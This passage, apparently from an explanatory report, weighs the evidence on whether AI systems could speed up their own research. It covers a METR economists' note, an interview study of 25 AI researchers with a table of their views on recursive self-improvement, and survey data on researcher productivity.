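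In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the estimate a first draft and its numbers "very loose". They say the greatest uncertainty is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They discuss several reasons why an acceleration might not last, such as shortages of data or compute for experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They therefore cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

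Chan and colleagues go a little further and think gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they rely on the same economic analysis, so their judgment adds little independent support. Company data also do not yet show a large, sustained speed-up in overall progress.

### What researchers expect

Because these measurements are so weak, the opinions of people who build AI may be worth considering. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven participants through publications, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

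| View or comment | Participants |
|---|---|
| Automated AI research is among the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 |
| AI will progress gradually from programming assistant to independent researcher | 17 |
| Technical limits give some reason to doubt explosive growth | 16 |
| Having good research ideas differs from carrying them out | 15 |
| Compute could limit progress | 11 |
| Data could limit progress | 5 |

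Field and colleagues report in one place that only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, and in another that all but one accepted it as possible. By either count, most participants thought it could happen, and most also saw obstacles to an intelligence explosion. These views are compatible, since an AI could improve its successors for years without causing one.

Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected it to require a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers see new systems first, but their employers benefit when investors believe in rapid progress. Several academics said that their profession rewards scepticism, and one mentioned the risk of looking like a crackpot. The disagreement may therefore reflect these incentives as much as differences in knowledge.

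The counts are also only a rough guide to opinion among AI researchers. People with strong views were probably more likely to accept the invitation. A single researcher developed the categories, and an AI model sorted participants' positions on some of the questions.

Participants also described evidence that would change their minds. One professor mentioned an AI that could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, and a researcher at a non-profit wanted to see AI make researchers ten times as productive. Since then, agents have taken over much of the programming at leading companies. But the typical answer in OpenAI's survey of its researchers implied a productivity gain of about two-thirds per person, far less than tenfold.
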